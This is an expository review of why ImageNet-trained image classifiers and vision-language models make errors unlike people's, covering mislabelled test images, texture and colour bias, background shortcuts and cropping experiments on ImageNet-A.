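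That conclusion may be somewhat too strong, because a model that is much more accurate than people can't have a high kappa with them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) makes this point about earlier comparisons and attributes at least part of the low consistency between people and models to their unequal accuracy. The measurements are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for kappa spanned about 0.2 even with 400 pictures, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines they were trying to assess. When they recalculated the published results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and models held up, but many of the reported differences between models did not.

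People also differ a good deal from each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares 45 models with ten people on Gestalt grouping, the way separate elements in an image appear to belong together. Between pairs of people, kappa averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The task is far from labelling photographs, but the spread is a reason not to treat "what a person would do" as one fixed pattern. On that task, a model with a kappa of 0.3 would be unusual by human standards but still within the human range.

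### What people get wrong at a glance

A ResNet-style classifier passes an image through its layers only once. A person can keep looking, and the visual cortex has many connections from later stages back to earlier ones. If this extra processing helps people avoid absurd errors, cutting it short should make their errors more like the machine's.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people to see whether images altered to fool networks also fool people who see them only briefly. Each trial showed a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns to stop further processing. The person then pressed a button to choose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The team had altered some of the photographs to make ten convolutional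 networks give the other label of the pair. The networks had an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The alterations were large enough to notice, but with unlimited time people generally still recognised the original animal or vegetable.

In Elsayed and colleagues' study, most participants made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the clean ones: 29 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 19 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 for the vegetables. To check whether the added patterns simply made the pictures harder to see, the team also added them upside down, which should spoil a picture just as much without pushing it towards the other label. Participants were less accurate with the pattern the right way up, clearly for the pets and vegetables but only marginally for the spiders and snakes.

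Another condition more directly ruled out loss of image quality as the only explanation. The team showed people a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards "dog", and they still had to choose between cat and dog. People picked the intended label more than half the time in all three groups.

In the most striking example, four of six people mistook an altered picture of a spider for a snake, compared with one of four who saw the original. These samples are tiny, and on average the changes affected people much less than machines. Two networks that the team had not used to make the pictures gave the intended wrong label in 57% to 89% of cases.

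The experiment shows that some of the patterns that mislead networks also influence human vision in its first fraction of a second. It doesn't show that a hurried person would confuse a dragonfly with a manhole cover, because participants chose between only two answers of the same broad kind and every misleading picture was crafted. Elsayed and colleagues also leave open why more time helps. The backward connections may make people robust, or people with unlimited time may have weaknesses that patterns made for these networks don't exploit.

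### When the label is wrong and the classifier is not

All of these comparisons assume that the official label is correct. If the label is wrong, a classifier's correct answer counts as an error, and possibly a very strange one.

ImageNet's labels for wild animals are often wrong. Luccioni and Rolnick asked 20 specialists to check the 13,450 validation images labelled as wild animals, 50 for each of 269 classes. The specialists judged 12.3% to be mislabelled. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half of the pictures were wrong. Black-footed ferret was worst at 98%, followed by rock crab and tailed frog at 96%, kit fox at 92% and goldfinch at 90%. The black-footed ferret is rare, nocturnal and endangered, and nearly all of the pictures labelled as one show domestic ferrets, many of them indoors. ImageNet's builders had collected the pictures through an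 image search and had members of the public, rather than specialists, confirm them.

The specialists found that 11.9% of the classes overlap with another class. For example, a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, but "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate labels, so a classifier can be marked wrong for correctly calling a meerkat a mongoose.

Whether a person would make these errors also depends on the person. Members of the public repeatedly mistook a domestic ferret for a black-footed ferret, but a specialist in carnivores would not. The specialist is the relevant standard for a monitoring project, so fine-grained errors matter as much as absurd ones.

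When an animal is mislabelled, a model that identifies it correctly is usually marked as making a fine-grained error, because the true animal tends to resemble the one on the label. A correct answer is more likely to be marked as an absurd error when the picture also shows a second object from the list, such as a mushroom under a dragonfly, and the model names that object instead of the labelled one. According to Guo, about 30% of ImageNet's validation images have a correct label but show more than one object from the list.

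Guo mainly wanted to know what remains when one keeps only the images that models get wrong, as ImageNet-A's builders did. He ran 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two separate groups had relabelled since the original release. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong. He then looked at the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in his main group, which were trained with ImageNet labels, got wrong. Among those the relabellers could decide, 61% had a wrong original label.

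This is because mislabelled images pass the filter far more easily. In the study, all 66 classifiers failed on about a fifth of the mislabelled images, but on less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. As the filter became stricter, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 each time the number of remaining images halved.

Another 26% of the decided images had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11%, or 204 images, showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers identified correctly. These are the images that builders of hard test sets look for, and they make up about four in every thousand validation images. Even these may include confusions between similar species.

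Wrong labels probably account for more of the shared failures than earlier work indicated. Meding and colleagues classed 11.5% of the validation set as "impossible" pictures and attributed only a small part of these to wrong labels. Guo later applied a filter of about the same strictness, which let through 10.8% of the images, and 41.4% of those were mislabelled, although the two studies used different models.

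Guo's numbers warrant caution. The two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the images, although the older one gives an even higher share of wrong labels among the 1,892, at 69%. AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under the direction of Guo, the study's only author, who has not yet released the code and data.

ImageNet-A has far fewer wrong labels than other filtered sets. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from pictures that a vision-language model misclassified in all 324 crops. About half the pictures come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo ran a version of the ImageNet-A filter on ordinary validation images of the same 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. In the published ImageNet-A, his annotator found wrong labels on 10% of images (confidence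 interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than the rate in ImageNet as a whole. This is most likely because the students checked the images by hand. The annotator missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control test, so the true rate in ImageNet-A may be nearer 14%.

Anyone counting absurd errors therefore needs to check the pictures as well as the labels. In an unchecked set, most of the images that every model gets wrong are mislabelled, and relabelling them will remove many of the apparent absurdities. Relabelling will remove far fewer on ImageNet-A, because correcting a label makes a classifier's answer right only if that answer fits the picture. If an iNaturalist user had labelled a damselfly as a dragonfly, a classifier that answered "manhole cover" would be wrong under either label.

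## Reliance on texture and colour instead of shape

Texture bias is one of the most influential explanations for why a network would label a picture of an insect "manhole cover". It is a model's tendency to classify objects by surface pattern, whereas people go by shape. A texture here is a pattern that looks much the same in every part, such as fur, gravel or wire mesh.

The argument is that training strengthens any pattern that raises the share given to the correct label, even if the pattern has little to do with what makes a thing a cat or a clock. Researchers call such patterns shortcuts. In ImageNet's photographs, small pieces of surface predict the label well, so a network can label most of its training pictures correctly by detecting fur, feathers or brickwork. If it is then shown a dragonfly whose wings or surroundings have a pattern like cast iron, it gives the label that goes with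 cast iron.

Researchers agree on how training works, but only experiments can show whether texture and colour in ImageNet's images are informative enough to identify objects without shape, and whether relying on them causes networks to make mistakes.

### Small patches are enough for most of ImageNet

In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that examine a picture one small square at a time. A BagNet adds up the evidence from all the squares but has no information about how they fit together, so it can detect a patch of fur but not whether four legs are attached to a body.

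*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and on restyled copies of them. A program made each copy by replacing the surfaces in the photograph with the brushwork of a randomly chosen painting, while keeping the large outlines roughly in place. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

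| Largest square the network can use | Ordinary photographs | Restyled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Whole picture (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The smallest squares contain 81 of a picture's 50,176 pixels (about 0.16%). A BagNet limited to squares of this size still included the right label in its top five for 70% of ordinary photographs. Its accuracy collapsed on the restyled ones, which suggests that the squares had been informative mainly because of the surfaces they showed.

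This is good evidence that a network can label ImageNet images from small patches. It doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, relies only on them. A square of 33 by 33 pixels can contain an eye or the tip of a beak, so even a BagNet may use some shape.

### A cat's outline and an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture point to different labels, to find out which cue ordinary networks follow. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, clock and bottle. All four networks in the experiment had labelled all of these pictures correctly. A program then combined the shape from one picture with the texture from another to produce 1,280 cue-conflict images.

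One picture shows a cat covered in elephant skin. ResNet-50 had labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. It labelled the combined picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, followed by "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. That left about 0.1% for all other labels, including those for cats.

Ten people saw the same 1,280 images, each for a fraction of a second, and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. Of the people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

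Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this design pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The program spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, so each image contained far more texture than shape. The texture also included colours and fragments of outline. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category as a silhouette, which may have encouraged them to rely on outlines when unsure.

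Their more basic objection is that the experiment shows only which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. The network may depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs but follow elephant skin in the test image because there is so much of it. These objections are good reasons not to interpret 22% as the share of decisions that ResNet-50 normally bases on shape. But the experiment shows that a strong enough texture can make a network ignore an outline that people recognise at a glance.

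### Metal, thin lines and a recoloured picture

The evidence from natural photographs is less tidy. While building ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and noticed that networks often apply a label wherever one visual feature of the class appears. Networks confused metal with sundials, and thin radiating lines with harvestmen, the long-legged relatives of spiders. They also applied the label "tricycle" to bicycles and circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators.

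The analog clock that the University of Tokyo's program labelled as several kinds of spider may be an early case of the same fault, although its radiating lines and circles are simple shapes rather than textures. In all of these errors, one part of the evidence was enough to produce the label even though the rest of the object was missing. Texture bias may therefore be one form of a wider problem that also includes misleading backgrounds.

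Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that some dragonfly errors came from networks relying too much on colour and texture. They changed the colours of one picture that a network had labelled "banana" with high confidence, and the network then labelled it correctly, though the caption doesn't name the true class. The shapes in the picture had stayed the same, so colour must have contributed to the error.

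But a wrong label can disappear after many kinds of small change, so a fuller test would compare the recolouring with, for example, an equally large change in brightness. Still, more than one recoloured version got the correct label, which makes a coincidence less likely.

In a related experiment for *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024), Blaine Hoak and Patrick McDaniel ran ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of textures with no particular object in them. The model labelled most honeycombed patterns "honeycomb", and its most common label for stripes was "zebra". "Manhole cover" was its second most common label for potholed surfaces, after "volcano", and tied for second on grids, far behind "window screen".

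For meshes, which look more like a dragonfly's wing, the top three labels were "window screen", "honeycomb" and "chainlink fence". So if texture caused the famous error, the pattern may have been on the ground rather than on the wings. The wings may also have resembled a window screen, but that label was not available to the network. The 200 classes of ImageNet-A include "manhole cover" but none of the top three labels for meshes.

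### Do natural adversarial examples have the wrong texture?

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) go much further in *Err on the Side of Texture*, claiming that texture bias explains why natural adversarial examples exist. Their evidence is that over 90% of these photographs contain a texture that is not typical of their true class. The strength of this evidence depends on how they decided which texture a photograph contains.

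Researchers ran 362,880 synthetic pictures of textures in 56 classes, such as striped, grid and fluffy, through ResNet-50 and several other networks. More than 25,000 of the pictures, about 7%, got an object label with over 96% confidence. Texture alone can therefore be enough to produce a confident answer.

They then calculated a Texture Association Value for each pair of a texture $i$ and an object label $j$:

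$$TAV_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1 - TH_i)\,PO_{ij}\,(1 - OH_j)$$

Of the four factors, $PT_{ij}$ is the share of pictures of texture $i$ that get label $j$, and $PO_{ij}$ is the share of texture pictures with label $j$ that show texture $i$. $TH_i$ is the entropy of the labels that texture $i$ gets, and $OH_j$ is the entropy of the textures that get label $j$. Entropy measures how spread out a set of shares is, and is zero when everything falls into one category. The pair "striped" and "zebra" therefore gets a high value only if the network labels most striped pictures "zebra" and rarely gives that label to other textures.

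The paper defines entropy as $-\sum p \log p$ but doesn't give a base for the logarithm or mention dividing by the maximum. If a texture's pictures are spread evenly over three labels, the entropy in natural logarithms is 1.10, so $1 - TH_i$ is −0.10. If both entropy factors are negative, their product is positive, and a texture with scattered labels can seem strongly associated with a label that fits many textures. Dividing each entropy by its largest possible value would prevent this.

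With only two textures, two labels and logarithms to base 2, the problem doesn't arise, because the largest possible entropy is exactly 1. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 striped pictures "zebra" and the other 10 "pillow", and does the reverse for 100 dotted pictures. For "striped" and "zebra", both shares are 0.9 and both entropies are 0.469, so the value is

$$0.9 \times 0.531 \times 0.9 \times 0.531 \approx 0.23$$

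Now suppose the network splits the dotted pictures evenly between the two labels and labels the striped ones as before. "Zebra" now covers 90 striped and 50 dotted pictures, so $PO$ falls to 0.643 and $OH$ rises to 0.940. The value drops to about 0.02, although the network still labels 90% of striped pictures "zebra". The measure therefore depends on how distinctive an association is as well as how often it occurs.

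To assign a texture to a photograph, Hoak and colleagues compared the shares that the network gave to all 1,000 labels with each texture's list of 1,000 association values. They picked the texture with the most similar list, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The procedure uses only the network's output and doesn't measure the surface in the photograph.

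A class's typical texture was the one assigned most often to its ordinary ImageNet photographs. Networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the typical texture than on the rest. In ImageNet-A, over 90% of photographs had a texture not typical of their true class, and up to 60% had a texture typical of the predicted class but not of the true one.

The 90% is not surprising even if texture plays no part in the errors, because a texture picked at random from the 56 would differ from the typical texture of the true class 98% of the time. The figure should be compared with the share of correctly labelled photographs that have an atypical texture, which the paper does not give. If that share is also high, an atypical texture can't be what distinguishes the errors.

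Even a low share would not be conclusive, because the assigned texture depends on the network's labels. If a network correctly gives most of its confidence to "zebra", the procedure will tend to assign "striped". If it labels a dragonfly "honeycomb", the procedure will tend to assign "honeycombed", whatever is on the wings and even if a confusing background caused the error. The gap of 67 percentage points has the same weakness, since a correct label makes the photograph more likely to get the typical texture.

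Hoak and colleagues checked the procedure against human judgement. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose the best of four textures for each, including the one the procedure had assigned. They chose the assigned texture in 61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If students guessed at random whenever they didn't see the assigned texture, they saw it in about 48% of the photographs.

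Agreement also varied, from over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" to 13% for "cobwebbed". For several snakes, the students chose "swirly" because of the coiled bodies, while the procedure had assigned "flecked", which fits the scales.

The students saw ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of which networks label correctly. A correct label often leads to a sensible texture, such as stripes for a zebra. The students didn't judge any photographs from ImageNet-A, which networks label incorrectly and on which the procedure is more likely to fail.

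Even if all the assigned textures were right, they would not explain every error. Over 90% of the photographs had a texture that didn't fit the true class, but at most 60% had one typical of the predicted class and not the true one. So roughly 30% or more had a texture typical of neither class, which doesn't explain why the system chose that particular wrong label.

The most direct evidence Hoak and colleagues give is several ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 labelled "honeycomb". The photographs show unrelated objects with very similar textures, so texture probably causes some of these errors. To find out how many, researchers could ask people to name the textures in ImageNet-A photographs without showing them the network's labels, or change the textures and see whether the labels change.

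### Training on restyled pictures

If texture bias causes most of these errors, a network without the bias should make far fewer of them. Geirhos and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by training a ResNet-50 on restyled photographs, which raised its share of shape decisions on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The network's design was unchanged, so the bias must come largely from the training pictures.

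That network's shape bias came with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, 60.2% instead of 76.1%. Training on both restyled and ordinary pictures, then further on ordinary ones, raised accuracy to 76.7%. Training on restyled pictures also made networks more accurate under many artificial distortions, such as noise and changes in contrast.

But Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on restyled images raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points, or about 10 more correct labels among 7,500 photographs. This is strong evidence that such training is not a cure, and it makes texture bias less convincing as a general explanation of these errors.

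This result doesn't rule texture out. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how strongly the network they trained on restyled pictures relied on shape over texture. If they also trained it on ordinary photographs, it may still have relied on texture in those. If they used only restyled pictures, its lower general accuracy could have hidden a benefit, because models less accurate than a ResNet-50 tend to score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Hoak and colleagues also cite later work by Yingwei Li, Qihang Yu and others, who trained networks to use both cues by showing them pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, and improved the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A.

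### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tried to avoid the problems of cue conflicts by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy a model lost. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the shape of parts such as an eye or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

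Twenty people did the same task. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
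| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept almost 80% of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the textures, but less than 30% when small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

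The comparison between texture and shape isn't quite fair, because the two changes differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's accuracy much more. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the tiles. In a control test with an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% when the researchers only drew the grid lines on the picture, and 7% when they also shuffled the tiles. Lost shape therefore explains much, but not all, of the drop in accuracy.

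Comparing observers within one column is safer, because they all saw the same change. When the texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2% of theirs. So the network still depended on fine surface detail roughly ten times as much as people did, even if it used more shape than the cue-conflict experiment had suggested. This fits Wolff and colleagues' finding that blurring pictures makes a model's errors more like people's.

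Burgert and colleagues also repeated the test on ImageNet with all 1,000 labels. A ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on average with smoothed textures and 24% with shuffled tiles, and 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Classes that depended unusually strongly on texture included the American alligator, the stingray and the sidewinder (a rattlesnake). Shuffling the tiles reduced accuracy unusually little for zebras, corn and stone walls.

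These results come from easy pictures. The researchers had mostly chosen the 800 photographs because a ResNet-50 labelled them correctly with high confidence, and they did not repeat the experiment on ImageNet-A. The test therefore measures what networks need to label a picture correctly, which may differ from what misleads them when they are wrong. A network that normally relies on the shape of an eye or a wing may use texture instead when the animal is small or partly hidden.

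Newer training made ResNet-50 less dependent on both local shape and texture without changing its design. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text, came closest to people in both shuffling tests and when textures were smoothed. On greyscale pictures, EfficientNet, a convolutional network, came slightly closer, keeping 98.7% of its accuracy against CLIP's 98.4%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the text helped because it encourages a model to match pictures by meaning instead of surface appearance. But CLIP also learned from far more pictures than the other models. DeiT, which learned from ImageNet without any text, kept 73.0% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, not far below CLIP's 75.8%, so the text may have added little.

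Colour mattered less than texture or local shape. When images were converted to greyscale, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 8% of its accuracy and MobileNetV3, a small network, lost about 14%, while people lost almost none. In a separate test that preserved only colour, networks lost nearly all their accuracy. Colour therefore seems to influence many decisions a little, and errors like "banana" probably also depend on other cues.

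Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of satellite and aerial images and found that smoothing the texture greatly reduced accuracy on all of them, more than on ordinary photographs or medical images. Converting the images to greyscale also reduced accuracy noticeably. They point out that surface pattern often distinguishes one kind of land cover from another, since a field or a residential area has no fixed outline in the way a cat does. Training a land-cover model to ignore texture could therefore make it worse.

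## Reliance on background and framing

The pattern that misleads a network can be in the background. A network that detects cows by the grass around them may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Conversely, a network might label a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it "herd of grazing sheep", as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) mention in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

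### Shortcuts and the ordinary use of context

Geirhos, Jacobsen and their co-authors define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test pictures similar to the training pictures but fails on pictures that differ from them systematically. The word also refers to the cue that such a rule is based on, like the grass around a cow.

To show how this happens, the team trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

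A network could have used any of at least three features to tell the moons from the stars in the training pictures: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures with the same arrangement can't show which feature it uses. Finding out requires pictures in which position and size vary independently of shape.

Using context can be reasonable. People react faster to an object in its usual surroundings, but their answers depend much less on the surroundings than a network's do. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a cue harmful if it is enough to produce a label when the object is missing. A birdwatcher who glimpses a blur at a hummingbird feeder may reasonably guess "hummingbird", but wouldn't report one at an empty feeder.

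### Average accuracy and the worst group

Suppose a project has 1,000 photographs, half of chamois (a mountain goat-antelope) and half of roe deer. In 95% of them the animal is in its usual habitat, which is rock for the chamois and forest for the deer. One classifier uses only the habitat. Another uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time in either habitat.

| Group | Photographs | Habitat classifier | Animal classifier |
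|---|---|---|---|
| Chamois on rock | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Chamois in forest | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Roe deer in forest | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Roe deer on rock | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

Anyone comparing overall accuracy would choose the habitat classifier, even though it can't tell the two animals apart. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group a classifier handles worst, is 0% for the habitat classifier and 90% for the other.

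This measure takes more work because someone has to record the background of every test photograph as well as the species. The groups that matter are also usually small, and with only 25 photographs, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

Training penalises the habitat rule only on the 50 exceptions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a harder test, with no such exceptions in training. Each of two similar species, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken, appears on only one kind of background in the training photographs, so they give a model no reason to rely on the animal rather than the background. Most of the test photographs reverse the pairing.

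The same problem occurs in real models. Waterbirds is a set of pictures made by pasting cut-out land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of the water birds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. For land birds, it scored 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. If the two kinds were equally common and 95% of each were on their usual background, overall accuracy would be about 93%, even though CLIP would misclassify about 30% of the water birds on land.

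*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it correctly identified only about 42% of the spiders photographed on a beach. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the beach background pushed its answers towards "crab".

### Feeders, snow and a swimming alligator

Hendrycks and colleagues noticed several errors on candidate images for ImageNet-A that seemed to come from the background. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Such errors are likely when each training label applies to the whole photograph.

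These were impressions from looking at many errors, but Neuhaus and his co-authors tested the feeder's effect directly. They found photographs that showed a feeder and no hummingbird, yet four ImageNet networks labelled them "hummingbird". Some showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also one of the labels. The team selected these photographs to demonstrate the error, so they don't show how often it happens.

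Only about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. But feeders appear in the training set only with the label "hummingbird", so they predict it perfectly there. A cue can therefore become a shortcut even when most photographs of the class lack it.

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for other harmful cues, using a program to propose candidates and people to check them. They found 322 in 233 classes. Different models tend to rely heavily on such cues for the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measures how much accuracy 89 models lose in each class when the usual cues are missing, and finds an average correlation of 0.69 between the losses of any two models.

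Hendrycks and colleagues report a different kind of error with the American alligator in ImageNet-A. The label for a swimming alligator changed erratically from frame to frame, and networks labelled other images of the animal "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". None of these labels fits a swamp, so the error isn't simply a habitat shortcut like using grass to identify a cow. Very little of a swimming alligator shows above the water, so the network probably has weak evidence for the correct label. Small changes in the ripples or the animal's position could then change its answer.

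### Cropping the background out of ImageNet-A

Li and colleagues tested their claim that ImageNet-A is hard partly because of its backgrounds. For example, stingrays in ordinary ImageNet photographs are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A are on the shore or in the air.

A network called ResNeXt-50 correctly labelled six of 100 photographs chosen at random from ImageNet-A. A program called Grad-CAM marked the regions of each photograph that contributed most to the label. In about 70% of the network's errors, these regions didn't overlap the object at all. The network labelled a stingray "volcano" with 87.8% confidence, a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with 72.8%, and a garter snake beside some stone "stone wall" with 32.2%.

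Such maps are only suggestive, so the team also tried to reduce the influence of the background. They used object detectors, programs that draw boxes around possible objects and label the contents of each box. They trained the detectors on ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around an object, and took the most confident label as the answer for the whole photograph. The detectors used larger images than the classifiers, so the team also retrained most of the classifiers on larger images for comparison.

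| Network | Classifier, usual image size | Classifier, larger images | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | not tested | 45.74% |

The ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 detectors had extra training with boxes, which may account for some of their gains. EfficientNet-B7 avoids this problem because it gained 7.65 percentage points without any new training. The team lacked the resources to train a detector around that network, so they took the 20 most promising boxes from another detector, ran the unchanged EfficientNet-B7 on each, and kept the most confident label. A version trained with additional crafted adversarial examples gained more, rising from 44.70% to 53.95%.

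Ten volunteers then cropped the photographs by hand. They dropped 127 that showed objects from several classes or that they couldn't recognise even with the label, which left 7,373. Accuracy rose to 25.17% for ResNet-50, 34.80% for ResNeXt-101 and 59.63% for the best EfficientNet-B7. ResNet-50 had started at zero, so almost any change to the pictures could have helped it a little. But ResNeXt-101, which wasn't used in the filtering, gained even more, about 29 points.

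Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network receives crops and whole photographs at the same size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 crops in which the object stayed close to its original size. For instance, an object 107 pixels wide went into an image of 112 by 112 pixels instead of 224 by 224. Accuracy on these crops was 16.94%. Removing the background therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement to 25.17%, and enlarging the object accounts for the other third.

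This split is only rough. ResNet-50 had trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels and may do badly on much smaller ones regardless of what they show, so the real contribution of the background could be larger. Size clearly mattered for the smallest objects. Among 868 photographs in which the object's longer side was at most 28 pixels, doubling the size of the crop raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

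Even the best network was wrong on about 40% of the cropped photographs. Li and colleagues also built a set of 3,286 photographs that were more tightly framed and that ResNet-50 couldn't label correctly even after cropping. The best EfficientNet-B7 got 49.57% of these right, while two people who had practised on the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. So background and small size explain many of the errors in ImageNet-A, but networks still do much worse than people when the photographs are tightly framed.

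### Can the background and texture explanations both be right?

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel attributed errors on the same photographs to texture, which they inferred from the networks' outputs using their Texture Association Value. This explanation is compatible with reliance on background, because a misleading texture can be in the background, as with the stone beside the garter snake and the planks under the lynx. Cropping the photograph removes both the texture and the background, so an improvement after cropping is consistent with either explanation.

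Cropping helps to show whether a misleading texture is on the object or in its surroundings. If it were usually on the object, removing the surroundings would do little good. ResNet-50's result at roughly the original size suggests that in about one photograph in six, the surroundings were enough to turn a correct label into a wrong one. Even in a tightly framed photograph, ResNet-50 labelled a monarch butterfly "apron", which Li and colleagues attribute to a piece of gauze above it. They blame unusual shapes for other remaining errors, such as a chameleon labelled "lynx".

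The dragonfly error is hard to explain in this way. The dragonfly's body is thin and its wings are transparent, so even a tight box around it includes a lot of the background. To find out whether the wings or the ground produced the label "manhole cover", someone would have to replace each separately and run the network again.

### Vision-language models and animals in unusual places

Vision-language models learn from far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains, so they might depend less on habitat. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested this with CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,100 iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and discarded photographs in which the animal was mostly hidden or small in the frame.

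They then ran a CLIP model zero-shot, meaning it was given the possible labels only as words and had no training on labelled photographs for the task. For each animal they kept one background on which the model did well and a less common one on which it did badly.

| Animal | Easier background | Accuracy | Harder background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
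| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Hand | 17.02% |

Across all 45 animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.13% to 36.95%. This drop overstates the general problem because the team chose the backgrounds based on this model's errors, much as Hendrycks and colleagues chose photographs based on ResNet-50's. But 20 other CLIP models, which were not used to choose the backgrounds, also did worse on the harder ones, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

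Some of this loss may come from differences other than the background, such as the bird's pose. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded. Waterbirds avoids this problem by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds, but the resulting pictures are artificial. CLIP does worse in unusual surroundings on both kinds of test, and this finding is more convincing because the tests have opposite weaknesses.

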